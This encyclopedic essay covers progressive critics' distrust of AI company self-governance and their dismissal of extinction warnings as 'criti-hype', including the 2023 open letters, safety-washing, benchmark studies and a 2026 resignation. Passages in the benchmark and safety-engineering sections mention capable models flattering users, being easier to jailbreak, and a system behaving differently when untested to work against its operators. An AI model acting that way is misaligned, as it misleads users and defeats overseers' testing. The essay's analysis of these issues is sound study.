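# Progressive distrust of AI companies and suspicion of extinction warnings

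## Who holds this view and what it responds to

Many of the AI industry's critics on the political left think that AI companies cannot be trusted to govern themselves, and that the safety rules these companies write, check and amend on their own are mostly public relations. They also think that warnings of human extinction from AI (the idea that advanced systems could kill or permanently disempower humanity, which some writers call "existential risk") are false, inflated, or at least convenient for the companies that repeat them. These critics want strict laws for AI companies, but they distrust another group of researchers who want strict laws out of fear of extinction. The argument between the two groups reached the general press in 2023 and flared up again in September 2026, when the heads of leading AI companies issued new warnings.

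### Two research communities

The critics come mainly from the AI ethics community, whose researchers and advocates study the effects of AI in use now, such as discrimination, surveillance, poor labor conditions and the concentration of power in a few firms. Its two main academic conferences, on fairness, accountability and transparency (FAccT) and on AI, ethics and society (AIES), both began in 2018. The AI safety community worries mainly about catastrophic failures of advanced AI, including loss of human control. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces the safety community to the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* later turned Bostrom and Yudkowsky's concerns into engineering questions, such as how to stop a system from earning its reward in ways its designers didn't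 intend. Effective altruism, a movement that aims to do the most good with the resources available, strongly influenced the safety community's priorities.

On Roytburg and Miller's account, if a program that scores job applicants marks women down, a safety researcher would tend to think its designers specified the objective badly, and would look for a better one. An ethics researcher would see the firm's past hiring habits repeated at scale, and would ask who chose the objective and whose interests it serves.

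AI ethics and AI safety researchers mostly ignore each other in print. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) used a language model to sort 3,555 papers from both fields by how seriously each engaged with the other field, and found that 95.4% did not engage substantially. Only 32 papers set out to reject the other field outright, about 26 from ethics (1.48% of the ethics papers) and 6 from safety (0.34% of the safety papers). The model's first scores agreed only moderately with the researchers' own, so these small counts are rough, but scoring error probably doesn't explain such a wide gap between the fields.

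Roytburg and Miller found a similar separation in who works with whom. In their set of 6,442 conference papers, 83.1% of the collaborations between repeat authors stayed within one community. That figure needs some care because they sorted authors by keyword, and just over half of the repeat authors (2,328 of 4,564) had used the vocabulary of both sides. The open hostility appeared mostly in open letters, press quotes and social media posts.

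### The critics and their organizations

The event that did most to form the critical side happened inside a company. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who had studied algorithmic bias at Microsoft Research, joined Google in 2018, intent, according to Communications of the ACM, on changing the system from within. She came to co-lead its Ethical AI team. In 2020 she, her co-lead Margaret Mitchell, the University of Washington linguist Emily Bender and others wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper about the costs of ever larger language models, among them the environmental cost, the biases that the models absorb from their training text, and fluent output that readers mistake for the work of a mind. (A "stochastic parrot" is a program that strings words together by probability, without any grasp of meaning.)

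On 2 December 2020 Gebru announced on Twitter that Google had "immediately fired" her. Google said she had resigned. The cause is also disputed. DAIR, the institute she later founded, attributes the dismissal to her complaints about workplace discrimination, while several of the headlines on the University of Washington's *Stochastic Parrots* page, where Bender collects press coverage, point to the paper. The two explanations are compatible, and both are consistent with the critics' main point about in-house ethics, which is that Google could end the employment of the people it had hired to find fault with its products.

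Exactly a year later, Gebru opened the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) with $3.7 million, according to Tech Brew's *Timnit Gebru debuts DAIR* (2021). DAIR's founding announcement, *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute* (2021), promised research "free from Big Tech's pervasive influence". Alex Hanna, who had also worked on Google's Ethical AI team, became its director of research. In 2025, Hanna and Bender published a book that describes AI as a "con". In her encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Bender argues that the term "artificial intelligence" was a marketing device from its first use in a 1950s grant proposal, and that it still lumps unrelated technologies together so that the most impressive ones can make the rest seem credible. If she is right, a forecast of what "AI" will do to humanity doesn't refer to any definite thing.

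The AI Now Institute works closer to legislation. It has been independent since mid-2022, takes no corporate money, and has Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West as its co-executive directors. Its leaders advised the US Federal Trade Commission on AI in 2021, and its staff testified before committees of both houses of Congress in June 2026. Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder who formerly worked at Google, has served as its chief advisor. Its 2025 report *Artificial Power* describes AI as "fundamentally about concentration of power in the hands of Big Tech". One chapter treats talk of the imminent arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), the loosely defined idea of a system that matches people at most tasks, as a mythology that advances the interests of the companies claiming to build it. Bender's suspicion starts from terminology and the AI Now Institute's from corporate finances, but they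 reach much the same conclusions.

AlgorithmWatch, a European advocacy group, says in its position paper *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) that it takes long-term risks seriously. It objects that AGI and "superintelligence" (a hypothetical AI that exceeds human ability across most domains) get outsized attention while highly capable models already urgently need governance.

### The letters of 2023

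In late March 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme technological risks, published an open letter. It asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and called on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not act (Daily Nous, *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems*, 2023). Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories in the first days, including Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two AI companies, Stability AI and Conjecture. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) reports that the total eventually passed 30,000.

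The institute had cited *Stochastic Parrots* in support of its letter, and the paper's authors objected at once. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," Mitchell told Reuters, which ran the story as *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. On 31 March the authors published a reply through DAIR (2023). They agreed with some of the proposals, such as systems for marking synthetic media, and with the statement that unelected tech leaders should not make decisions about AI. They called the rest "fearmongering and AI hype". They wrote that the institute had addressed none of the harms already under way, and listed the exploitation of workers and mass taking of data, the flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in few hands. They traced the omission to longtermism, the view that the interests of people in the far future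 should weigh heavily in what we do now, and called it a dangerous ideology.

The reply connects the two beliefs most directly in its argument about responsibility. It argued that talk of "powerful digital minds" treats the machine as the agent and draws responsibility away from the firm that built it. "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders," it said. It therefore called for laws that would require builders to document and disclose training data and model architectures, and would hold them accountable for what their products put out. It also called for the people most affected to have a say, including artists, gig workers and the data workers traumatized by filtering the systems' output.

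The Future of Life Institute answered the same day in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023). It called present harms "deeply concerning" and said that work on them did not exclude work on later ones. In response to the charge of hype, it conceded that it might be wrong about AGI, but argued that the consequences would be profound if it was right. It was also more charitable to the labs than its critics were, believing that the labs would themselves like a pause but felt competitive pressure to carry on.

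The charge of self-interest did not fit well at this stage, because a nonprofit was asking the leading companies to stop work. Mitchell said the letter's narrative "benefits the supporters of FLI". The evidence was largely about money and ideas. For example, the Musk Foundation gave FLI about $4.2 million in 2021, making it the largest listed donor, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*.

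On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic among the signatories. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most cited scientists, also signed, but Meta's leaders did not. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, also named misinformation and malicious use as immediate risks, but the only AI risk the statement mentioned was extinction.

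The people warning about AI were now also selling it. Bender wrote that the "AI bros" were shouting "Look a monster!" to distract from data theft, energy use and the scaling of biases. Goudarzi (2023), who reported her reply in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, asked why anyone would keep releasing and improving a technology that gave them such grave fears. The AI researcher Deborah Raji asked in Vice why something had to count as an "existential risk" to matter. Critics already had a word for such warnings, "criti-hype", which the historian Lee Vinsel coined for criticism that relies on the hype around a technology and adds to it.

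### Two beliefs, four combinations

Distrust of AI companies is easy to confuse with disbelief in extinction risk because the same argument seems to support both. If companies talk about AI only to make money, then their safety promises and their warnings are both advertising. That is a reason to discount what companies say, but it does not settle how powerful systems will behave.

Distrust of AI companies and suspicion of extinction warnings do not imply each other. If advanced AI can escape human control, worthless safety rules make a catastrophe more likely, so a person who thinks a company's rules are worthless has a reason to fear extinction more. A person who thinks the extinction warnings are nonsense could still think the company respectable. Even if the warnings are nonsense, the company may or may not test its products for bias or pay its data workers properly.

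A warning can also be self-serving without being false. Smoke alarm makers profit from warnings about fire, and houses do burn down. Bristow and colleagues list several ways in which extinction talk benefits technology companies, including publicity, recruitment and investment. They report that some ethics researchers want the safety side to admit this whether or not the concern is valid, which is a smaller request than asking it to drop the concern.

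All four combinations have real holders.

| | Extinction warnings are warranted | Extinction warnings are false or self-serving |
|---|---|---|
| **Companies cannot be trusted to govern themselves** | Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute | Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and DAIR |
| **Companies may largely govern themselves** | Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, signatories of the Center for AI Safety statement | Marc Andreessen, venture capitalist |

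Tegmark's place in the table is based on more than the 2023 letter. In February 2026, responding to an ultimatum from the US Department of War, he said that people's safety and rights must not be "at the mercy of a company's internal policy" and asked lawmakers to write the limits into law. The company heads fit the lower row less neatly, since the Future of Life Institute noted in 2023 that leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind had called for regulation. They belong there because, in the meantime, they are building the systems they warn about under their own rules.

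Andreessen set out his position in a June 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*. He called the idea that AI would decide to kill humanity a category error, and he wanted companies to be free to build as fast as they could. He trusts competition and offers little support for company safety policies, so in his case "may govern themselves" means that the state should mostly stay out.

### Who counts as progressive

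"Progressive" refers here to people in the upper right cell of the table who reach it from the left, through concern about corporate power, labor, and racial and economic inequality. The AI Now Institute addresses its 2025 report to those "challenging corporate consolidation, economic injustice, tech oligarchy, and rising authoritarianism", a fair description of the group. The label does not cover the whole AI ethics community, much of which does technical work on fairness and stays out of the dispute. It does not cover the whole left either. Bristow and colleagues point out that the left and the right are each divided over whether to take the risk of uncontrollable AI seriously. People in the group can also work in industry. Mitchell was chief ethical scientist at Hugging Face, an AI company, when she criticized the pause letter.

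AlgorithmWatch holds only part of this view. It wants binding rules and is irritated by AGI talk, but it accepts that long-term risks are real. Investors and engineers in Andreessen's camp, some of whom belong to the loose movement for faster AI development called "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, hold a different part. They agree with the progressives that extinction warnings are hype, and often that large companies use them to obtain rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. They conclude that governments should regulate less, while the progressives want governments to regulate the same companies for reasons other than extinction risk.

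These partial overlaps make it easy to mistake one group for another. In the blog post *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, an AI safety researcher imagines future historians trying to work out why the ethics people took the safety people for accelerationists, while the accelerationists took the safety people for ethicists.

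## Why company self-governance is called safety-washing

"Safety-washing" means presenting work or promises as safety measures when they do little to reduce danger. Critics who use the word against AI companies are updating a complaint from the late 2010s, when the same companies talked more about "ethical AI" than safe AI. Critics at the time cited leaked emails and first-hand accounts of committee work, and they directed some of their criticism at the AI ethics community itself.

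### The older charge of ethics-washing

In *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, Wagner (2018) credits the term "ethics-washing" to a talk that Chris Marsden gave in Cambridge in May 2018. Wagner complained that policymakers who could not or would not regulate technology were turning to "ethics" as the easy option. He described a conference panel at which a member of Google DeepMind's ethics team kept stressing how ethically the company was acting. DeepMind was then in a scandal over the transfer of 1.6 million people's health records without a legal basis. In Wagner's telling, she blamed this on the British government.

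Wagner wanted to keep ethics in technology, and he set minimum conditions for taking a company's commitments seriously. The company should involve outsiders early, submit to independent oversight, explain its decisions, and keep a stable list of standards that it can justify. It should not offer ethics in place of legal rights, and it should state what happens when its commitments conflict with the law.

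Rodrigo Ochigame, who had spent 14 months as a graduate student researcher on AI ethics at the MIT Media Lab, went further and alleged that industry promotes "ethical AI" as a strategy. In The Intercept's *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (2019), Ochigame described three ways governments can handle a controversial technology: leave it to voluntary principles, require technical adjustments that barely affect profits, or restrict or ban its use. Industry tends to support the first two and oppose the third, a position that "ethical AI" suits well. When San Francisco and three other cities banned official use of facial recognition, Microsoft was lobbying in Washington state for a milder law that would require tests for bias. Ochigame added that big firms may even prefer a mild law to no law because they can afford the compliance staff, so a company's request for regulation does not by itself answer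 the charge.

The inside evidence concerned the Partnership on AI, which Microsoft, Google, Facebook, IBM and Amazon founded in 2016. In 2018 its staff drafted a statement on a California bill that expanded the use of algorithms in deciding whom to jail before trial. Ochigame's group had concluded from its research that courts should not use these tools at all, while the draft treated their bias as a technical problem that better data could fix. Joichi Ito, the lab's director, complained privately that the Partnership would "water down" his group's objections. The final text conceded that many experts oppose detaining anyone on a score alone, but, as Ochigame pointed out, none of the major member firms sold such tools, so the concession did them little harm.

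This is one participant's account, and Ito maintained that the founders' intentions had been better than the result. It is also awkward for today's critics, because Ochigame's list of organizations that had taken money from technology companies included the AI Now Institute, which no longer takes it, and the Media Lab's ethics fund helped create the fairness conference that became FAccT.

Critics of company self-governance cite the drafting of the European Commission's ethics guidelines for AI. The Commission appointed 52 experts to write them, and Klöver and Fanta, in *No red lines*, counted 26 from companies and their lobby associations and four specialists in ethics. One of the four, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, was assigned to draft "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never permit, with a colleague from the retailer Zalando. They proposed several, including scoring citizens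 and identifying people automatically by their faces. Industry members pressed for the term "red lines" to be removed, and it was. Metzinger defined ethics-washing as joining an ethical debate to postpone or prevent law. In the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he called such debates "elegant public decorations" for an investment strategy, though he also thought the guidelines were the best in the world on their subject.

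The same drafting process complicates the idea that talk of distant catastrophe serves industry. Metzinger had also helped to write a section on long-term risks, including systems that escape control. It was removed after two fellow academics, the ethics scholars Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, threatened to withdraw if it stayed. The document ended up with neither the red lines nor the long-term risks that Metzinger wanted in it.

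Later critics joined the two themes. Tafani, in *What's wrong with AI ethics narratives*, argues that technology companies replace costly questions of structural injustice with science fiction, and law with self-regulation. Biopolitical Philosophy's *From Bioethics to AI Ethics* (2026) restates the charge against the makers of language models, arguing that they typically hire ethicists to approve projects they have no intention of slowing down.

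Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, agreed that companies use moral language as a façade, but warned that some of their critics had begun to treat moral philosophy itself as nothing more than that. Critics of safety work can make the same mistake if they judge research only by whether a company benefits from it.

### How a promise can stand in for a law

Taken together, these accounts describe a mechanism, and it works even if everyone in the company is sincere.

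Company self-governance begins with a promise that the company writes for itself. Microsoft, Facebook, Google and IBM all published principles or bias-testing tools in 2018, the same year the press exposed Facebook's data breach and several firms' contracts with the military, immigration authorities and police. The current equivalent is the frontier safety framework, in which a developer names dangerous abilities that a model might acquire and says what it will do if the model acquires them. Publishing such a promise requires little of the developer at first, because its conditions lie in the future.

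The company then gets credit for its promise from outsiders, who can read the document but see too little of its conduct to check whether the promise is kept. They may now see less than before. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), *The 2026 AI Index* gives an average score of 40 on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades how much developers disclose, down from 58 in the previous release. Respected partners add to the credit. One of Ochigame's colleagues objected that the American Civil Liberties Union and MIT lent their names to the Partnership on AI without having any power in it.

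The company or its trade association then uses this credit to argue that a law would be premature because industry is already handling the problem. Klöver and Fanta report that the expert group in Brussels suspended its discussion of legislation in November 2018 for fear of not finishing the voluntary guidelines. Even a temporary delay can help companies, since a product can spread widely in a few years.

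Finally, keeping the promise starts to hurt the company's business, perhaps because a rival is ahead or a valuable contract conflicts with it, and the company rewrites the promise. Nobody outside has standing to object. The company can even get credit again by presenting the new version as an update. The record of each promise shows how often AI companies have done this, but they clearly can, because they control the text.

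Outside enforcement most directly discourages companies from rewriting their commitments. If a regulator or court can penalize a company for dropping a commitment, a higher cost of keeping it is no longer enough reason to drop it. Enforcement also affects what companies promise in the first place. A company that expects a regulator to hold it to its word will promise only what it means to do, and will then deserve the public credit it gets.

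An auditor without enforcement powers can tell the public whether a company kept its word, so the company does not get credit it hasn't earned, but the company can still abandon the promise. A law that obliges companies to follow their own published policies stops quiet breaches, but a company can publish a weaker policy next month and follow that. Only a requirement that the company cannot rewrite prevents this, which is why these critics ask for statutes rather than better promises. Even then, a company that helps to write the statute may get one that demands only what it would have done anyway, which is Ochigame's middle category.

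The claim about delay is the weakest part of the argument. Neither Ochigame nor Metzinger establishes how fast legislators would have moved without voluntary principles, which they would need to do to show that the principles held back the law. The guidelines may have delayed regulation in Europe, but they did not prevent it. The EU's AI Act of 2024 bans social scoring and restricts police use of live facial recognition, so two of Metzinger's deleted red lines returned in some form as binding law.

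### Safety scores that track general ability

Companies also support their safety claims with test scores, and the safety-washing charge against these scores is statistical. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) uses the word for misrepresenting gains in general ability as gains in safety. The two lead authors worked at the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind the 2023 extinction statement, and its director, Dan Hendrycks, was a co-author. So the most careful evidence for a complaint that progressives often make about AI safety work comes from people who fear extinction.

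The researchers asked whether a model's score on a safety benchmark (a standard set of test items) measures anything beyond how capable the model is. They put 26 chat models' results on 12 ordinary ability tests, in areas such as mathematics, medicine and reasoning, on a common scale. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of tests that best separates the models. This "capabilities score" captured 70.8% of the variation among the chat models. For each safety benchmark, they calculated the Spearman correlation between the models' rankings on the benchmark and on the capabilities score. The correlation is 1 if the two rankings are the same, −1 if one reverses the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated.

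An invented example with five models shows the calculation. Ranks, from lowest to highest, are in parentheses.

| Model | Capabilities score | Safety test A | Safety test B |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | −4 (1) | 31 (1) | 55 (3) |
| Q | −2 (2) | 45 (3) | 70 (5) |
| R | 0 (3) | 40 (2) | 48 (1) |
| S | 2 (4) | 62 (4) | 66 (4) |
| T | 4 (5) | 70 (5) | 52 (2) |

The correlation between capability rank and safety rank is 1 − 6S ÷ (n(n² − 1)), where S is the sum of the squared differences between each model's two ranks and n is the number of models. With five models, the divisor is 120. On test A only Q and R swap places, so S is 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. A company could raise its score on test A by training a bigger model and then announce that it had become safer. On test B, S is 26 and the correlation is 1 − 156/120 = −0.3, so a bigger model would not reliably raise the score.

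Ren and colleagues counted correlations below 0.4 as low. These are some of their results for chat models:

| Benchmark | What a high score is supposed to show | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts; used in research on supervising stronger AI | 0.888 |
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral norms | 0.822 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.812 |
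| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.787 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.332 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 0.285 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts meant to defeat safeguards | −0.314 |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinions | −0.668 |
| WMDP, biology part | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.875 |

"Safetywashing: Do AI Safety Benchmarks Actually Measure Safety Progress?" found that around half of the safety benchmarks largely measured general ability. These included the tests for alignment and for supervising stronger systems, which are central to the AI safety community's program, but few of the tests for bias, a central subject of AI ethics. One exception was the part of the bias test BBQ that gives the model enough context to answer correctly, where scores correlated with capability at 0.768. BBQ's makers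 intended that part as a control, but Google DeepMind reported it as a safety result.

The negative numbers mean that more capable models flattered their users more and knew more that could help someone build a weapon. The second result is almost built into the benchmark, which gives higher scores to models that know less about weapons, but it does show that models can become less safe as they become more capable.

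The method has limits, some of which Ren and colleagues acknowledge. A test with a low correlation may still be a bad test. A high correlation does not make the property being tested worthless, because some kinds of safety may really improve as models improve, in which case researchers should spend their effort elsewhere. With 26 models, chance alone produces correlations of about 0.2 in either direction, so the difference between 0.33 and 0.45 means little. Ren and colleagues also offer the average correlation between one ability test and another, 0.675, as a yardstick. That is too lenient a standard for calling a safety test redundant, because any test tends to correlate more strongly with a composite of twelve tests than with a single noisy one. The 70.8% figure implies that a typical ability test correlates with the composite at about 0.84. ETHICS, TruthfulQA and QuALITY still look like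 ability tests by that standard. Chatbot Arena, a ranking by users' votes that Ren and colleagues also put on the capability side, scored 0.621 and looks less like one.

The study also does not show that companies mislead anyone on purpose. Ren and colleagues name public relations as one cause of safetywashing. They also name the habit of counting whatever a safety team publishes as safety research, and the temptation to describe ordinary work as safety in grant applications.

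Research has since moved to agents, which are models that act through software tools, and found a different pattern. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of agent-safety benchmarks, the correlation between capability and safety was −0.44 in the original set of models and +0.07 among the 2026 models alone. Adding the new models to the original set raised the correlation by 0.27, but the 95% interval ran from −0.25 to +0.78, so the shift may be noise. The differences among similarly capable models are more informative. OpenAI's o3-mini had a safety score of 0.99, Grok-4.3 had 0.70 and DeepSeek-V3 had 0.19, which suggests that developers' choices affect these scores a good deal and that the scores don't just measure capability. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a review of the field, notes preliminary evidence from several benchmarks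 that more capable models are easier to attack or more likely to misbehave. On tests like these, a company can't make itself look safer just by building a more capable model.

Companies can still easily make themselves look good by choosing which safety tests to use. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (2026) lists 195 safety benchmarks and gives examples of the same metric name being used for different calculations.

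### What engineers mean by a safe system

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Khlaaf and Myers West of the AI Now Institute accuse AI companies and AI safety organizations of "safety revisionism", which means taking terms from safety engineering and stripping them of their meaning. This objection is more basic than a dispute over the choice of benchmark. Their paper concentrates on military uses, but the argument is general.

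An international engineering standard defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". To apply it, someone has to decide how much risk is tolerable, and someone has to show that the system stays below that level. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, proposed an early limit for nuclear power. He said the risk of death should never exceed one in 10,000 per person per year, about the level people accept in routine living, and designers should aim far lower. Starr thought engineers should estimate the risks and, in a democracy, representative institutions should decide how much to accept.

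Dividing the rate of dangerous events by the tolerable rate of accidents gives the factor by which safety equipment must reduce the risk. Suppose that pressure in a vessel rises dangerously once in ten years, and that the authorities will tolerate a rupture no more than once in 50,000 years. The relief valve must then cut the risk by a factor of 5,000, so it may fail on at most one demand in 5,000, or 0.02%. This requirement falls into the third of four Safety Integrity Levels, which covers failure on 0.01% to 0.1% of demands.

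The operator then has to prove that the valve meets the figure. Testing alone would take about 15,000 demands without a failure to give 95% confidence, so engineers also calculate reliability from the failure rates of the parts. Two valves that each fail once in 100 demands will both fail once in 10,000, provided that nothing disables them together, and engineers spend much of their effort looking for things that could. The operator puts all this into a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. Aviation regulators likewise approve a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, and no certificate covers vehicles in general.

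Against this standard, Khlaaf and Myers West find company frameworks deficient at nearly every point. Google DeepMind's framework describes using a safety case to set a robustness target, which is backwards, because a safety case is supposed to show that a system meets an existing target. Other frameworks commit companies to showing that a model will not "cause large-scale catastrophe" without defining a catastrophe or giving a probability. Company evaluations mostly test what a model can do in general, or have testers provoke it into harmful output (companies call this "red-teaming"), and neither approach estimates how often the model will fail in a given job. Most agent benchmarks share this weakness. The *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis* review counted 40 that test behavior, of which 34 run in sandboxes (closed test environments) and 26 allow only a restricted set of tools. A company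 can truthfully report that its testers found few dangerous outputs even if no one has set an acceptable limit.

Khlaaf and Myers West think the worst problem is political. No public body has set a threshold, so the company sets it and decides how many deaths are acceptable. They partly blame extinction warnings, which they say companies and safety organizations use, along with an alleged arms race with China, to justify rushing AI into military use. This criticism fits some people who warn of catastrophe, but not the thousands who signed the 2023 letter asking the companies to stop training larger models.

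AI safety researchers have a substantial reply, which is that these methods presuppose a specified system. A relief valve has one job, known parts and known ways to fail. A general-purpose model learns its behavior from data, and people use it for tasks its makers never foresaw. The danger that worries these researchers most also undermines the statistics. Fifteen thousand successful trials are evidence about the next demand only if the valve behaves the same way when nobody is testing it, and a system that worked against its operators might not. Capability evaluations are a way around the problem, because if a model cannot help make a pathogen, nobody needs to estimate how often it would, but this argument no longer holds once the model can.

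Khlaaf and Myers West agree that assessing "general" safety is intractable. They conclude that engineers should assess each use separately, and that a model that cannot meet the threshold for a critical use should not be used for it. They also think the old methods have some use for AI, and in 2022 Khlaaf co-wrote a hazard analysis for models that write computer code.

In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, Kasirzadeh (2025) tries to bring the two sides together by treating AI safety as the latest branch of a field that includes aviation and nuclear safety. She expects that measurable standards would leave companies less room for speculative pledges about preventing doomsday. She answers the objection that present methods cannot scale up to superintelligence by pointing out that aircraft inspection also began crudely and improved over decades of learning from failures. People who fear extinction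 will find this the weakest part of her case, because it assumes that people will survive the failures and can learn from them.

Assessment by use can keep an unreliable model out of a power station, but it does not cover harm that a model causes during training or testing, before it has any approved use. Someone who takes loss of control seriously would also want a threshold for development.

The reply does not justify company self-governance, however. The difficulty of specifying a general-purpose model explains why a company cannot yet prove that its system meets a given level of risk, but not why the company should choose that level.

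## Why extinction warnings are called criti-hype

Critics who dismiss AI companies' safety promises as advertising often dismiss the companies' extinction warnings as advertising too. They usually call these warnings "criti-hype", a term first used to criticize the industry's critics.

### Vinsel's first targets

Lee Vinsel introduced the word "criti-hype" in his February 2021 Medium essay *You're Doing It Wrong*. He applied it to criticism that he said "both feeds and feeds on hype", made by people who saw themselves as the industry's opponents. Shoshana Zuboff had argued in *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019) that companies such as Google and Facebook gather enough data on people to predict and steer their behavior. Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, made a similar case about social media in the Netflix film *The Social Dilemma* (2020).

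Vinsel objected that both had taken the companies' sales talk at face value. Facebook tells advertisers that it can find the right people and change what they buy. A critic who says that Facebook manipulates minds accepts this claim and calls it evil, without asking how well targeted advertising works. That helps Facebook, because advertisers who doubt its boasts have less reason to doubt the same claim from a hostile Harvard professor. Joseph Bernstein made the same point about the panic over online disinformation, which he said "supports Facebook's sales pitch". Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* quotes the passage.

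Vinsel thought academics gained from this too. Grants for studying the ethics of nanotechnology and other emerging fields had followed the excitement about those fields, so scholars who questioned a field's promise put their own grants at risk. He borrowed the historian David Brock's phrase "wishful worries" for problems that would be nice to have compared with the ones people actually face. In 2024 he was still criticizing progressive academics who denounce technological harms but study technologies too new to have caused any, according to Critical Studies of Education & Technology's *Start Where the Pain Is*.

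The charge of criti-hype doesn't accuse anyone of lying. The critics Vinsel describes believed what they wrote, and they could have avoided their mistake by checking whether the technology did what its sellers said.

### From critics to companies

By 2023 people were using the idea against the sellers themselves. Brian Merchant wrote in the Los Angeles Times that OpenAI had the most to gain if everyone believed its product could remake or unmake the world, and that a company selling "fearsome power" need not worry about scaring off customers. A Vice podcast applied Vinsel's word to AI doom, as something people tell you "when they're selling something". In 2026, The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* paired Anthropic's regular warnings with the tens of billions of dollars it then raised. By October, *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026), written for the British campaign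 Pull The Plug, had defined criti-hype in this new sense, as "the use of hyperbolic self-criticism to promote the power of tech".

Vinsel uses "criti-hype" for outsiders who believe too much about a technology's power, while Jones uses it for insiders who are selling something. The two accusations need different evidence. To show that Zuboff's work was criti-hype, Vinsel only had to show that targeted advertising is weaker than she said. To show that a company's warning is criti-hype in Jones's sense, a critic has to know why the company gave it, or at least what it did for the company's business.

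The shift also changes how much the speaker knows. Zuboff worked largely from what companies disclosed or boasted about, while someone who trains models for a living sees results that outsiders don't. Their job gives them a motive to exaggerate, but it also gives them knowledge worth hearing, and the word "criti-hype" covers only the motive. The older meaning is still useful, though, because a reporter who repeats an AI company's warning without checking it is doing what Vinsel complained about.

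### The resignation of September 2026

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then briefly at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He said the people building AI earnestly believed that it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

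Coxon anticipated this criticism, writing "This is not a marketing stunt" in a thread that the Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* reproduces at length. He said that executives and senior researchers, if anything, toned down their language for the press and were more frightened in private. He thought that many people at OpenAI had not taken in what was at stake, and that people at Anthropic had, but believed nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. He wanted companies and countries to coordinate, and thought that preventing a global race might require temporarily banning improvements to models' capabilities.

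Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (the attempt to make AI systems do what their makers intend), replied that Coxon was right. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote, and he put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He believed that Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. He said the risk from present models was low, but he was worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors with little human help.

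Samuel Marks, another Anthropic safety researcher, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees tended to be more concerned. He said they continued anyway because of "a mixture of commercial incentives" and the belief that they were racing less responsible rivals, according to TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026).

Coxon repeated Hubinger's qualification about present models on CNN, saying that there was "no risk of extinction" right now and that today's systems could at worst hack something and damage infrastructure. The extinction warning was therefore about machines that nobody had yet built, and it depended on a forecast of how quickly the companies would build them. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* also reports that he told WIRED his colleagues called the next year or two "crunch time for humanity".

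His post passed 100 million views within days. A similar post by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in May 2024 complaining that safety had taken second place to products, had drawn 6.1 million, and one by Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026, drew about a million in two days. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives these counts and also describes the political reaction. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, called the risk "scary as hell". Bernie Sanders was already working on a bill to pause AI development, and in Britain a former Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence. The Pentagon rejected the warning, according to the page title of *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026).

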